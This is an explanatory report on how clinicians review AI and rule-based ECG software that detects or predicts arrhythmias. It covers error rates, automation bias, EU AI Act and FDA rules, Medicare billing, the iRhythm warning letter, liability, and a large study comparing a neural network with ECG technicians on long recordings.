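# Clinician oversight of AI that detects and predicts heart rhythm disorders

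## How software reads heart rhythm and where clinicians check it

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Clinicians use it to diagnose arrhythmias (abnormal heart rhythms), heart attacks and other conditions. Most modern ECG machines contain a program that analyses the recording and prints a suggested diagnosis, which the clinician usually sees alongside the trace. Newer programs, built with machine learning, also read recordings that last for days, and some estimate the chance of an arrhythmia that has not yet appeared. All of these programs make mistakes, so health systems rely on a clinician to review the automated reading before it becomes the final report, a step called an overread.

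### What the trace shows

Each normal heartbeat starts with an electrical impulse in the upper chambers of the heart, the atria, and passes down to the ventricles, which pump blood to the lungs and the body. The impulse produces a small bump on the trace, the P wave, as it crosses the atria, and a tall spike, the QRS complex, as it crosses the ventricles. A T wave follows as the ventricles recover. In sinus rhythm, the normal pattern, one P wave comes before each QRS complex and the beats are fairly evenly spaced. The standard hospital recording lasts ten seconds and shows the same beats from twelve angles, called leads, while a watch records only one lead.

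In atrial fibrillation (AF), the atria quiver instead of beating. The P waves disappear and the QRS complexes come at irregular intervals. Atrial flutter, a related rhythm disorder that doctors treat with the same anticoagulants, produces a regular sawtooth pattern between the QRS complexes. AF lets blood pool and clot in the atria and raises the risk of stroke about fivefold, according to *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network*. A patient whose AF goes undetected misses treatment that could prevent a stroke.

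Ventricular tachycardia starts in the ventricles, which makes the QRS complexes wide. StatPearls' *Ventricular Tachycardia* (2026) defines it as three or more such beats in a row at more than 100 a minute, and attributes most sudden cardiac deaths in the United States to it. In complete heart block, no impulse gets from the atria to the ventricles. P waves and QRS complexes occur independently, and the ventricles beat slowly or may stop. The usual treatment is a pacemaker. In asystole, the ventricles do not beat, the trace is flat, and the patient has no circulation. A loose electrode also produces a flat trace, so staff look at the patient as well as the screen.

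A false diagnosis also does harm, though it is harder to see. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) followed up 89 Swedish primary care patients whose ECG program had wrongly reported one of these two rhythms. Doctors started twelve of them on anticoagulants, drugs that cause a major bleed in roughly 3 to 4 of every 100 people who take them for a year. They sent ten patients to an emergency department. The records showed no major bleed among the twelve, and five of them later got the right diagnosis. But the researchers point out that a recorded diagnosis tends to persist, and it can affect treatment years later.

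### Written rules and trained networks

The older kind of program applies written rules. It finds the QRS complexes, looks for P waves, measures the intervals and compares them with thresholds people have chosen. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* gives the example of first-degree heart block, a mild delay in conduction. The program reports it if the PR interval, the time from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, exceeds 200 milliseconds.

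A neural network learns a task from examples and has no such list of criteria. *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network* (Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a stack of transformations. During training, developers feed in recordings that already carry a diagnosis, compare the network's output with that label, and adjust the network's weights to reduce the difference, repeating the process many times. Ribeiro's team used more than two million labelled ECGs from a telehealth service in Minas Gerais, Brazil. A trained network typically returns a score for each rhythm, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a score counts as a finding.

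The labels used to train the software can be wrong. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz, 2026) notes that developers can extract them in bulk from the diagnostic reports in hospital archives. If a clinician signed off on a false reading of AF, that error can enter the training set as a correct label.

A reviewer who doubts a rule-based program's report of first-degree block can measure the PR interval. A neural network supplies no criterion to measure, so the reviewer has to read the trace afresh. *Artificial intelligence for electrocardiographic diagnosis of perioperative myocardial ischaemia*, a scoping review of ECG software for a different task, lists transparent logic and easy auditing among the advantages of rules, but this applies only to rules that have been published. Lindow and colleagues knew of no publication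 that describes in detail how programs identify AF on a standard 12-lead ECG, and could only suppose that the rules combine missing P waves with irregular beats.

The mistakes they found fit that guess. In about half of the false readings, extra beats had made an otherwise normal rhythm irregular. In another case, a patient's left leg moved during the recording, and the program classified the resulting ripples as flutter waves. In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025) show a device reporting a pacemaker's rhythm as atrial flutter, and true AF as sinus rhythm with heart block. They judged about 39% of automated readings from 526 patients to be wrong, but that figure is not an error rate for rhythm alone because it covers every sort of finding, including enlarged chambers and signs of poor blood supply.

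Rule-based programs and neural networks are both in routine use. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz (2026) write that many clinical workflows for the standard 12-lead ECG still consist of a rule-based reading followed by a clinician's overread. Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles used successive versions of one rule-based program, GE's Marquette 12SL, from 2011 to 2023. By 2022, neural networks were also in use for ambulatory monitoring, in which patients wear a recorder at home for days or weeks. Fiorina, Maupain and colleagues (2022) tested one in routine practice in *Evaluation of an Ambulatory ECG Analysis Platform Using Deep Neural Networks*.

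### Who checks the output

A hospital's 12-lead ECG may get two checks. The clinician at the bedside looks first, because treatment may not be able to wait, and a physician responsible for overreads later edits and finalizes the text. In an emergency department, checking can fall to the doctor running the shift, according to one of the 23 British clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025). A few physicians may do much of the finalizing. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) examined 159,630 ECGs finalized by 104 physicians at Cedars-Sinai. Eight of those physicians accounted for about half, even after the researchers reduced their share by sampling. In primary care there may be no second reader.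 The Swedish doctors asked a cardiologist about nine of the 89 false readings, and the cardiologist corrected all nine.

A patch worn for two weeks records more than a million heartbeats, and no physician reads them all. Usually, an ECG technician, a trained non-physician, scans and labels the recording with the software's help, and a physician then reads a report with selected strips. Some services have dropped the technician and use direct-to-physician reporting, in which AI selects the episodes the physician sees and nobody scans the rest.

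Hospital telemetry, the continuous monitoring of inpatients, leaves much less time for review. An alarm goes to a nurse or monitor technician, who has to decide at once whether the rhythm it reports is real.

A consumer watch gives its reading to the wearer, and a clinician, often a primary care physician, checks it only if the wearer asks. Avidan, Weizman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Primary Care Physicians' Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation* that European guidelines call for "a physician with expertise in ECG rhythm interpretation" to confirm the diagnosis but do not define that expertise. Of the 196 Israeli primary care physicians in their study, half saw watch ECGs every month, and almost half had low confidence in reading them.

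Unlike detection, which names a rhythm present in the recording, prediction gives a risk score that estimates the chance of a rhythm the recording does not show. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz describe a product that displays probabilities of heart failure or pulmonary hypertension in the ECG viewer of the patient's electronic record, and a score for future AF could appear in the same place. The clinician who opens the chart reviews the score but cannot confirm it by examining the trace more closely.

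### Counting the errors

Three measures describe how often the software is right, each in a different way. The counts below come from *Accuracy of diagnosing atrial fibrillation on electrocardiogram by primary care practitioners* (Mant, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2007), which tested one program on ECGs from people aged 65 or over in English general practices. Two cardiologists made the diagnoses treated as correct, and a third settled disagreements. The program is old, but the measures are calculated the same way for any detector.

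| Software output | AF present | AF absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AF | 179 | 21 | 200 |
| Not AF | 26 | 2,221 | 2,247 |
| No rhythm diagnosis | 10 | 99 | 109 |
| Total | 215 | 2,341 | 2,556 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the software finds. It found 179 of 215, or 83%, if the ten cases without a diagnosis count as missed. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of the software's positive findings that are true, here 179 of 200, or 90%. Negative predictive value is the share of its negative findings that are true, here 2,221 of 2,247, or 99%.

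That last number makes the software look better at finding AF than it is, because the 26 missed cases are a tiny part of the negative readings but 12% of all the AF in the group. Finding them would also take a lot of checking. A reviewer would go through about 86 negative readings to find each missed case, compared with about ten positive readings to find each false alarm.

PPV also depends on how common the disease is. About 8% of the people in this group had AF. If the program had the same sensitivity and false alarm rate in a group where 1% had AF, its PPV would fall to about 48%, meaning more than half of its positive findings would be false. A vendor's PPV is therefore a poor estimate of the PPV in a clinic whose patients are younger or healthier than those in the vendor's test.

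### What gets past the reviewer

Accuracy figures for the software describe what arrives on the reviewer's desk. What happens to the patient depends on the review as well:

Chance that an error reaches the patient = chance that the software is wrong × chance that the reviewer leaves it uncorrected

The last term is the uncorrected-error rate, the share of wrong automated readings that the reviewing clinician lets stand. In the Swedish study, the program reported AF or flutter in 988 patients and was wrong in 89 (9.0%). The physician's own interpretation was on file for 77 of those errors, and in 36 of them (47%) the physician had accepted the error. Multiplying 9.0% by 47% gives 4.2%, so about one in 24 of the program's AF or flutter readings was a false diagnosis that the physician did not correct. The result would be 3.6% if physicians corrected all twelve errors with no interpretation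 on file, and 4.9% if they corrected none.

This formula covers only false positives. Lindow and colleagues collected ECGs on which the program had reported AF or flutter, and did not search the rest of the region's 15,799 recordings for cases it had missed. Missed cases need a separate calculation that starts with the share of negative readings that are wrong. The formula also leaves out errors that reviewers introduce. The English general practitioners, who read the same ECGs without seeing the software's output, wrongly reported AF 111 times where the software had reported none.

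Errors survive review partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking independently. A clinician may accept a wrong output, such as a printed "atrial fibrillation" above a trace of sinus rhythm with extra beats. A clinician may also miss an event because the software did not flag it, as when a physician looks at the selected strips from a two-week recording and never opens the hour that contains the ventricular tachycardia. In the second case, the report contains no statement about the event for the physician to question. In the watch study, the odds of a misreading were about 32 times higher when the watch had failed to recognize AF and about 16 times higher when it had falsely reported AF, which suggests a strong effect in both directions.

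The published figures vary too widely to justify assuming a value for the second term of the formula, for instance by supposing that a qualified doctor will catch nearly everything. Lindow and colleagues cite two hospital studies in which physicians left 24% and 15% of false AF readings uncorrected, compared with 47% in Swedish primary care.

The reviewer's accuracy when working alone is not a safe substitute either, because software and people tend to misread the same traces. In the study by Mant and colleagues, general practitioners made 99 readings of traces that showed AF and missed it in 20 (20%). The software had missed AF in 16 of the 99. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, the doctors should have missed about three of those 16, but they missed eight. They never saw the software's output, so automation bias cannot explain the overlap; some traces are simply hard to read. An uncorrected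 error in routine care therefore does not prove automation bias, and hiding the software's answer would not have protected every one of the Swedish patients.

Clinicians' accounts of their own habits don't settle how common automation bias is. Several of the doctors whom Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed had learned early on to ignore the automated reading, and a few compared it with their own. If everyone ignored the reading, automation bias would hardly exist. The Swedish records suggest that doctors are less consistent in practice, although they concern other doctors in another country.

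Edits are easy to count because the hospital's system stores both versions of the report, but the count doesn't measure how many errors physicians miss. At Cedars-Sinai, physicians changed 31.3% of the automated reports. Chiu and colleagues counted any difference in the text as a change, so a reworded sentence counts the same as a deleted arrhythmia, and an unchanged report may be right or may contain an error that nobody caught. The share of edited reports fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023, as newer versions of the program came in. Either better software or reviewers' growing trust in it could explain that decline. If, for example, an update cut wrong readings from 9% to 6% while the share of those errors left uncorrected rose from 47% to 70%, about as many errors would reach patients as before. To find out which had happened, the hospital would need experts to reread a sample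 of the ECGs without seeing either report.

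## What regulators and payers require of the reviewing clinician

The main European and American rules regulate the software, the vendor's instructions and the choice of reviewer, but they do not require hospitals to do that kind of rereading. Payers add conditions about the report the reviewer writes.

### How ECG software becomes high-risk in the EU

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply only to AI systems classed as high-risk. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Medical Device Regulation is one of those laws. It puts software that informs diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher, and devices in those classes must be assessed by a notified body, an organisation that a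 national authority has designated to check devices. Software that detects AF on an ECG, or estimates the risk of it, will therefore normally be high-risk.

It is less clear whether the Act covers older rule-based programs. Its recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written by people, which seems to describe a program that compares a PR interval with 200 milliseconds. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the new list of system types for notified bodies includes expert and knowledge-based systems. A vendor could argue either way, and medical device law applies to the program in both cases.

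The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component". AI that serves only user assistance, service efficiency or automation no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health. On a plain reading, software that sorts strips for an ECG technician should still count if its failure could hide a run of ventricular tachycardia, even if the vendor describes it as an efficiency tool. The narrower definition is irrelevant where the software is itself a medical device.

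### What vendors and hospitals owe under the AI Act

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. They postpone Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording, and they rewrite Article 4.

| Duty | Who owes it | When it binds for medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Vendor and hospital | Since 2 February 2025; weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
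| Article 14, design for human oversight | Vendor | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26, assigning and supporting the overseer | Hospital or clinic | 2 August 2028 |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The person in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. The vendor must also enable that person to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 14 does not specify how, so a vendor might do anything from putting a warning in the manual to hiding the software's diagnosis until the clinician has entered one. The article generally requires two competent people to verify a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but it has no equivalent requirement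 for a diagnosis.

The vendor can build oversight measures into the product or list them for the customer to carry out. A hospital should look for this list before it signs a contract, because Article 26 will require it to follow the instructions for use.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A hospital must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also monitor the system's operation, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and report serious incidents. Hospitals can easily overlook the need for authority, for example when a technician can spot a false AF label but has no permission to remove it. Neither the Act nor the European guidelines on watch recordings define competence for reading ECGs.

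Article 4 covers all AI systems, high-risk or not. It originally required vendors and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. One reason for the change, according to the recitals, is the burden on smaller firms. A hospital can probably comply by offering suitable training, even if some reviewers learn little from it.

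The 2028 date has a large exception. If a vendor has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before 2 August 2028, the high-risk duties do not apply to that model until its design changes significantly. According to the recitals, this exception also covers later units of the same model. A clinic could therefore buy an ECG analyser in 2029 and have no Article 26 duties for it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a public hospital needs to find out whether it counts as a public authority. It should also ask the vendor whether retraining the neural network would count as a significant design change, since the Omnibus does not settle that.

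The European Commission may narrow Article 14 for device makers before it applies to them. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that vendors can skip the overlapping requirements in the AI Act. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 but not Article 26, so using it would not change the hospital's duty to choose a competent reviewer.

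### Device status and labelling in the United States

In 2016 Congress removed some clinical software from the legal definition of a medical device. Decision-support software must meet four criteria to be excluded, and the first rules out software that analyses a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reissued its guidance on the criteria on 29 January 2026. According to the transcript published by the consultancy Innolitics as *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the agency counts an ECG waveform and a QRS complex as patterns. Software that detects arrhythmias in them therefore remains a device even if a clinician carefully reviews its output.

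The same reasoning applies to a score for future AF if the software computes it from the trace. A score based on other information may be regulated less strictly. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, unless it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Two risk scores in the same patient's record may therefore have had very different scrutiny.

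Once a clinician overreading an ECG has written "atrial fibrillation" on the report, the FDA treats that description as medical information. Other software may use it without counting as a device, provided the software meets the remaining criteria. An error the clinician left in the report could then affect a treatment recommendation from software the FDA does not oversee.

Automation bias comes up under the fourth criterion, which requires that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. In their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) cover both forms of the bias and add that it gets worse in urgent situations, when the user has too little time to consider other information. The FDA therefore considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is before accepting that a clinician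 can review the basis independently.

This has no direct effect on arrhythmia detectors, because they already fail the first criterion. The FDA guidance is non-binding and gives reviewers and hospitals no duties. For a buyer, its most useful part is the list of information that software outside the device rules should provide: a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, the data they used, the validation results, and anything known or unknown about the patient that is relevant to the output. A hospital can ask a device vendor for the same information.

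A device's labelling sets out the clinician's role. Makers of ECG software usually reach the market through a 510(k), in which the FDA clears a product as substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA's *iRhythm Technologies, Inc. MARCS-CMS 643474* (2023), a warning letter, quotes the indications cleared this way for the company's Zio QX system, a patch monitor. The system's reports go to the intended user "to render a diagnosis based on clinical judgment and experience", and it is not for critical care patients. The indications assign the diagnosis to a clinician but set no specialty, minimum reading time or number of strips to open, which leaves the quality of the review to local practice.

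### What Medicare pays for

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, divides a long recording into billable parts. Since 2021, separate codes have covered the recording, the scanning analysis with its report, and the physician's review and interpretation. One set of codes is for recordings of more than 48 hours and up to seven days, and another is for longer ones of up to fifteen days. The physician's code does not specify how much of the recording the physician must open, so a physician who reads only the selected strips bills the same code as one who also searches the unflagged hours.

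Under Medicare's claims manual, a physician who wants separate payment for interpreting an ECG in an emergency department must write a report similar to one that a specialist in the field would prepare. The manual gives "EKG-normal" as an example of an insufficient note. The rule discourages a bare signature, but it concerns the report's form, so a complete, well-written report that repeats the software's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation would satisfy it.

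Companies that process long recordings often enrol in Medicare as independent diagnostic testing facilities. Such a facility needs a supervising physician who is proficient in the tests it performs, and its technicians need a state licence or a national credential. These requirements cover staff qualifications but not how many wrong readings the staff correct.

### The iRhythm warning letter

On 25 May 2023, after an inspection the previous summer, the FDA sent iRhythm a warning letter about the Zio AT, a patch that transmits suspected arrhythmias to a monitoring centre while the patient is still wearing it. According to the letter, the company cited Medicare's rules for these facilities to explain a serious failure.

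The patch could transmit at most 100 events triggered by the patient and 500 detected by the software. After that, it stopped sending data for review. The labelling did not tell physicians about this limit. When a patch neared or reached the limit, a small alert appeared on the report, with no explanation of what it meant or what to do next. Patients were not notified. iRhythm responded that it notified the healthcare provider when a patch approached the limit and offered a replacement. The FDA found this inadequate because the physician needs to understand the limit before the patch reaches it.

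Patches were meant to reach the limit only rarely, but they reached it more often than iRhythm expected. Complaints went back to at least 2019 and included two deaths, as well as significant arrhythmias that physicians had not heard about. The FDA did not claim that an earlier alert would have saved either patient. The sequence is clearer in three other complaints, in which the patch reached its limit, a significant arrhythmia followed, and the prescribing physician learned of it only from the final report, after monitoring had ended.

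The second failure involved patients whose registration was incomplete. The system kept collecting their ECGs, but nobody could read them. iRhythm had known about this since 2017, and the inspectors confirmed 39 examples. The records they cited included cases of AF and an abnormally slow heart rate, both of which should have prompted a call to the physician. The company argued that this was not a fault, because Medicare billing required the registration details. The FDA replied that a device cannot serve its purpose if nobody can analyse or report its data.

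The FDA had cleared the device for patients who did not need real-time monitoring, but iRhythm promoted it for "high-risk patients" and "near real-time monitoring". A physician who believed the advertising could reasonably have been reassured by hearing nothing from the monitoring centre. The company had also changed an algorithm in 2019 without seeking a new clearance, although the FDA considered that such a change could cause missed detections.

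Skill in reading ECGs would not have helped with events that were never transmitted from the patch or were held up by an incomplete form. An uncorrected-error rate would not include them either, since it counts only the readings a reviewer receives. To find such gaps, a clinic would have to check its list of patients wearing a monitor against the monitors still transmitting, and follow up any patient whose monitor is not.

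iRhythm had begun a recall in September 2022, before the letter arrived. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0183-2023*, a copy of the agency's entry, records it as Class II, the middle of three grades. It describes a labelling update covering both the registration delay and the transmission limit. The company also went back through 999,328 complaints and sent the FDA 13 reports of possible harm or malfunction. It had reported the two deaths about 11 and 13 months after learning of them, against a deadline of 30 days. The letter itself did not directly restrict sales or require a withdrawal, according to Bloomberg Law's *IRhythm Receives FDA Warning Letter After Inspection* (2023). In September 2024, BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'Irhythm Technologies Inc.'* carried news of a further inspection at two sites, where the FDA and the company disagreed over whether complaints of skin irritation should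 have gone to the agency.

### Who may be liable

A patient harmed by a wrong reading could bring a claim against the clinician, the hospital or the maker. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) considers the division of responsibility between them legally unresolved. His paper is a philosophical argument about software that classifies bone marrow cells, and he does not survey court cases. But the three parties he identifies could also be responsible for a wrong ECG reading: a clinician who accepted a recommendation without enough scrutiny, a developer whose model was foreseeably overconfident, and an institution that installed the model without safeguards.

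In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed a patient to sue a device maker under state law even though the FDA had cleared the device through the 510(k) process. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court barred most such claims for devices with the stricter premarket approval. ECG software usually takes the 510(k) route, so clearance does not generally protect its maker from lawsuits. Many state courts also hold that the maker of a prescription device meets its duty to warn by warning the physician. A maker that never told physicians about a transmission limit would have trouble using that defence, though this is an inference from the doctrine, not a ruling on the Zio AT.

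Courts would mostly apply ordinary negligence law, comparing the reviewing clinician's conduct with what a reasonably competent clinician would have done. If a physician signs off on a false reading of AF and the patient bleeds on anticoagulants, the patient's lawyer can argue that the P waves were visible on the trace, and the AI's maker can point to labelling that leaves the diagnosis to clinical judgement. The physician can argue that competent colleagues would have accepted the same reading. The Swedish figures might support that defence, but a court can find a common practice careless.

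If the software correctly reports AF, the physician changes the report to sinus rhythm, and the patient then has a stroke, the hospital's system has probably kept the original reading. The patient's lawyer could use it to show that the correct answer was available to the physician. A short note explaining the change would help the physician. Knowing that the original reading is kept could also make clinicians reluctant to overrule the software, even though the purpose of an overread is to correct its errors. It is not known whether liability has this effect on ECG readers.

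A hospital may be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own. A claimant might allege that the hospital gave the overread to someone without the training, or allowed too little time for it. Once Article 26 applies, a European claimant could cite a breach of it as evidence of fault, but no court has yet considered that argument.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and will cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must show a defect, damage and a link between the two, but not that the maker was careless. The Commission dropped its plan for a separate directive on AI liability in 2025, so each country's law still governs claims against clinicians and hospitals.

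### Whether a qualified reviewer is enough

Most of these rules assume that a qualified person who looks at the output will catch its errors. The Swedish primary care doctors were qualified to interpret an ECG, yet they failed to correct almost half of the false readings. The cardiologist they consulted made no such mistakes in nine cases, so expertise probably helps. But nine is a very small sample, and a cardiologist who missed 28% of such errors would still catch all nine about one time in twenty. The doctors had also chosen those cases themselves, perhaps because something already looked wrong.

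None of the rules requires a hospital to prove that its reviewers catch errors. Article 14 comes closest, since it requires a design that people can oversee "effectively". A regulator could interpret that word as requiring test results from the vendor, such as how often clinicians using its screen correct a wrong reading, but the Act does not specify such a test. Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor the system's operation, not the reviewer's performance, and vendors' duties to monitor their products after sale also focus on the system.

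The Commission could still close part of this gap. It must write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26 and, by 2 September 2027, publish guidance on vendors' monitoring plans, with a voluntary template. The template could include a field for the uncorrected-error rate, but the Omnibus does not require that field.

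## Choosing what humans review in recordings that last days or weeks

A physician who overreads a two-week recording usually sees only a few minutes of it, so whoever selects those minutes decides which arrhythmias the physician reviews.

### The usual chain and its alternatives

Software, a technician and a physician usually handle a recording in turn, and the technician can do much of the work. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) describes how technicians at an American testing facility went through each recording in full. They verified every event the software had detected, relabelled noise, and checked each moment when the patient had reported a symptom. They also looked at the fastest and slowest heart rates and scanned the heart rate trend for irregular stretches.

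A clinic can divide the work differently:

| Arrangement | What people look at | Arrhythmias that nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Usual chain | A technician scans everything; a physician reads selected strips | None in principle, but the physician depends on the technician's selection |
| Review everything | Every recording, whatever the software reports | None |
| Review only flagged episodes | A physician reads what the AI selected | Any that the AI did not flag |
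| Review on the patient's request | Recordings the patient asks about | Any in the other recordings |

Clinicians can realistically review every 30-second recording from a watch or handheld device, but they can seldom review everything a patch records. The number of people who check a finding also varies. *Design and rationale of the RISC-trial* describes a protocol for patients who have fainted, in which an experienced clinician analyses each five-day recording on an AI platform and a second expert independently checks the result.

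AMALFI, a British trial of screening for AF, used fewer checks. Wijesurendra, Pessoa-Amorim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)* that older people at raised risk of stroke received a patch by post, wore it for two weeks and posted it to iRhythm, whose Zio AT patch had led to the FDA's warning letter. The company's neural network analysed the recording, technicians classified the candidate findings, and a report went to the trial team in Oxford, who did not overread it. AF and other urgent findings went straight to the patient's general practitioner (GP). The network had outscored the average cardiologist in an earlier test, but *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* cautions that the test set was internal.

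During the pilot, GPs received the full report on every patient, which was too much for them to deal with. Of 118 reports, 110 listed supraventricular tachycardia (SVT), a fast rhythm that starts above the ventricles, and only four listed neither AF nor any incidental finding. GPs spent time investigating these findings and referred some patients to cardiologists, although most of the findings were of uncertain importance. The trial team then sent full reports only if somebody asked for them or the patient had new AF or a finding that needed action, such as complete heart block or a pause of more than six seconds. A clinic that sets up long recordings therefore has to decide which correct findings the physician needs, as well as who will remove the wrong ones.

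### How DRAI MARTINI compared AI with technicians

DRAI MARTINI, a study by Johnson and colleagues, is the largest direct test of whether AI could take over the technician's scan. The researchers randomly sampled 14,606 American patients whose doctors had ordered monitoring between 2016 and 2019, most often for palpitations, fainting, dizziness or possible AF. The recordings lasted 14 days on average. During the patients' care, 167 technicians had labelled them with the help of an older program that compares the shapes of beats. The researchers then ran a neural network called DeepRhythmAI on the same recordings, none of which it had been trained on.

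Nobody could reread all 211,010 days of recording, so the researchers checked a sample. A script searched the recordings in random order for one type of rhythm at a time and cut out a 34-second strip wherever the AI, the technicians or both had labelled that rhythm. It took at most one strip per patient for each rhythm and each method. The search ended at 500 strips for each critical arrhythmia and 250 for each less serious one, or when the recordings ran out. This produced 5,235 usable strips, including 2,236 for critical arrhythmias.

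Seventeen panels of three experts, mostly cardiologists, then labelled the strips beat by beat. They did not know why the script had chosen a strip or how the AI and the technicians had labelled it. Each expert worked alone first, and the panel settled any disagreement. The panel's answer counted as correct.

The critical arrhythmias were AF or SVT lasting at least 30 seconds, ventricular tachycardia lasting at least ten seconds, complete heart block of any length, and pauses of at least 3.5 seconds. The paper calls these pauses asystole, though most are far shorter than a cardiac arrest. The researchers counted a diagnosis as missed only if a reader overlooked every episode of that arrhythmia in the patient's recording, so a technician who found two of seven AF episodes was not counted as missing the diagnosis.

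By this measure, the AI's sensitivity was 98.6%, against 80.3% for the technicians. In the main analysis, the AI missed 3.2 diagnoses per 1,000 patients and the technicians missed 44.3, about 14 times as many. The paper's discussion gives a ratio of 17, which comes from a secondary analysis that did not count mistaking one critical arrhythmia for another as a miss.

The next table shows how many patients per 1,000 each reader reported correctly and wrongly for each arrhythmia, with the AI's figure first.

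| Arrhythmia | True findings, AI / technicians | False findings, AI / technicians | PPV, AI / technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| AF | 124.4 / 114.7 | 26.7 / 14.3 | 82.3% / 88.9% |
| SVT | 57.8 / 34.9 | 24.1 / 18.1 | 70.6% / 65.8% |
| Pause of 3.5 seconds or more | 29.4 / 23.2 | 15.4 / 2.1 | 65.7% / 91.2% |
| Complete heart block | 7.4 / 4.2 | 7.0 / 1.3 | 51.2% / 76.3% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 6.6 / 4.6 | 17.7 / 2.2 | 27.2% / 67.7% |

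Almost half of the technicians' missed diagnoses were SVT, which is usually less dangerous than the last three rhythms in the table. But the technicians also missed about 12 diagnoses of those three rhythms per 1,000 patients, while the AI missed fewer than one. Technicians were about 8 times as likely as the AI to miss a diagnosis in recordings of one or two days, rising to 18 times as likely in recordings of eight days or more. Johnson and colleagues suggest time pressure, overload and the older program the technicians used as partial reasons.

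Many of the AI's extra findings were relevant to the reason for monitoring. In *Detection of indication-relevant and incidental arrhythmias on ambulatory ECG recordings*, Johnson, McIntyre and colleagues (2025) sorted the same patients' arrhythmias by whether they matched that reason. In people monitored for fainting or dizziness, the AI found 115 relevant arrhythmias per 1,000 recordings and the technicians found 64. The relevant arrhythmias included some rhythms outside the critical list, and the researchers did not report whether finding relevant arrhythmias changed anyone's treatment.

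### The physician's share of the false findings

Without technicians, more of the false findings reach the physician. The AI produced 12 false critical findings per 1,000 days of recording and the technicians produced 5. For 1,000 patients monitored for 14 days each, the load is:

- AI: 14,000 days × 12 per 1,000 = 168 false critical findings
- Technicians: 14,000 days × 5 per 1,000 = 70 false critical findings

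That is one for every six patients with AI and one for every 14 with technicians. These totals count events and exclude cases where a reader confused one critical arrhythmia with another, so they do not match the sums of the table's columns. The paper's ranges around both rates are wide, so the rates are a rough guide for any particular clinic.

The totals also leave out the less serious rhythms. One is second-degree heart block, in which some impulses fail to reach the ventricles. The AI wrongly reported it in about 8% of the patients who did not have it (a specificity of 91.9%), compared with 0.5% for technicians (99.5%). Sending physicians every such finding would add far more work than the critical arrhythmias do.

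If a physician takes two minutes to reject each critical false alarm, the additional 98 per 1,000 patients would take a little over three hours, surely less than technicians would have spent scanning the recordings.

The bigger concern is that false reports could make physicians less attentive, above all to ventricular tachycardia. The AI's positive predictive value for this rhythm was 27.2%. Among 1,000 patients, it would report ventricular tachycardia in about 24, of whom only about seven would have it. Technicians would report it in about seven, of whom about five would have it. A physician who has just rejected several of the AI's reports in a row may look less carefully at the next one, which could be for a patient at risk of sudden death. The physician would then be too ready to disbelieve the software, which is the reverse of automation bias.

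The AI correctly reported ventricular tachycardia in 6.6 patients per 1,000 and the technicians in 4.6. The AI's advantage in correct diagnoses would disappear if physicians wrongly rejected just 30% of its true reports and none of the technicians'. For complete heart block, the figure is 43%.

Johnson and colleagues did not test how physicians handle these reports, so nobody knows how close real practice would come to those percentages. Some evidence suggests doctors can read such material well. In a study by Jortveit and colleagues, summarised in *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection*, 40 GPs reviewed ten long patch recordings and identified arrhythmias with a sensitivity of 98%. But a study of ten recordings cannot show what doctors do after months of mostly false reports.

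### What the comparison leaves out

The script collected only strips that the AI or the technicians had labelled, so the panels never reviewed arrhythmias that both had missed. Both sensitivity estimates are therefore probably too high.

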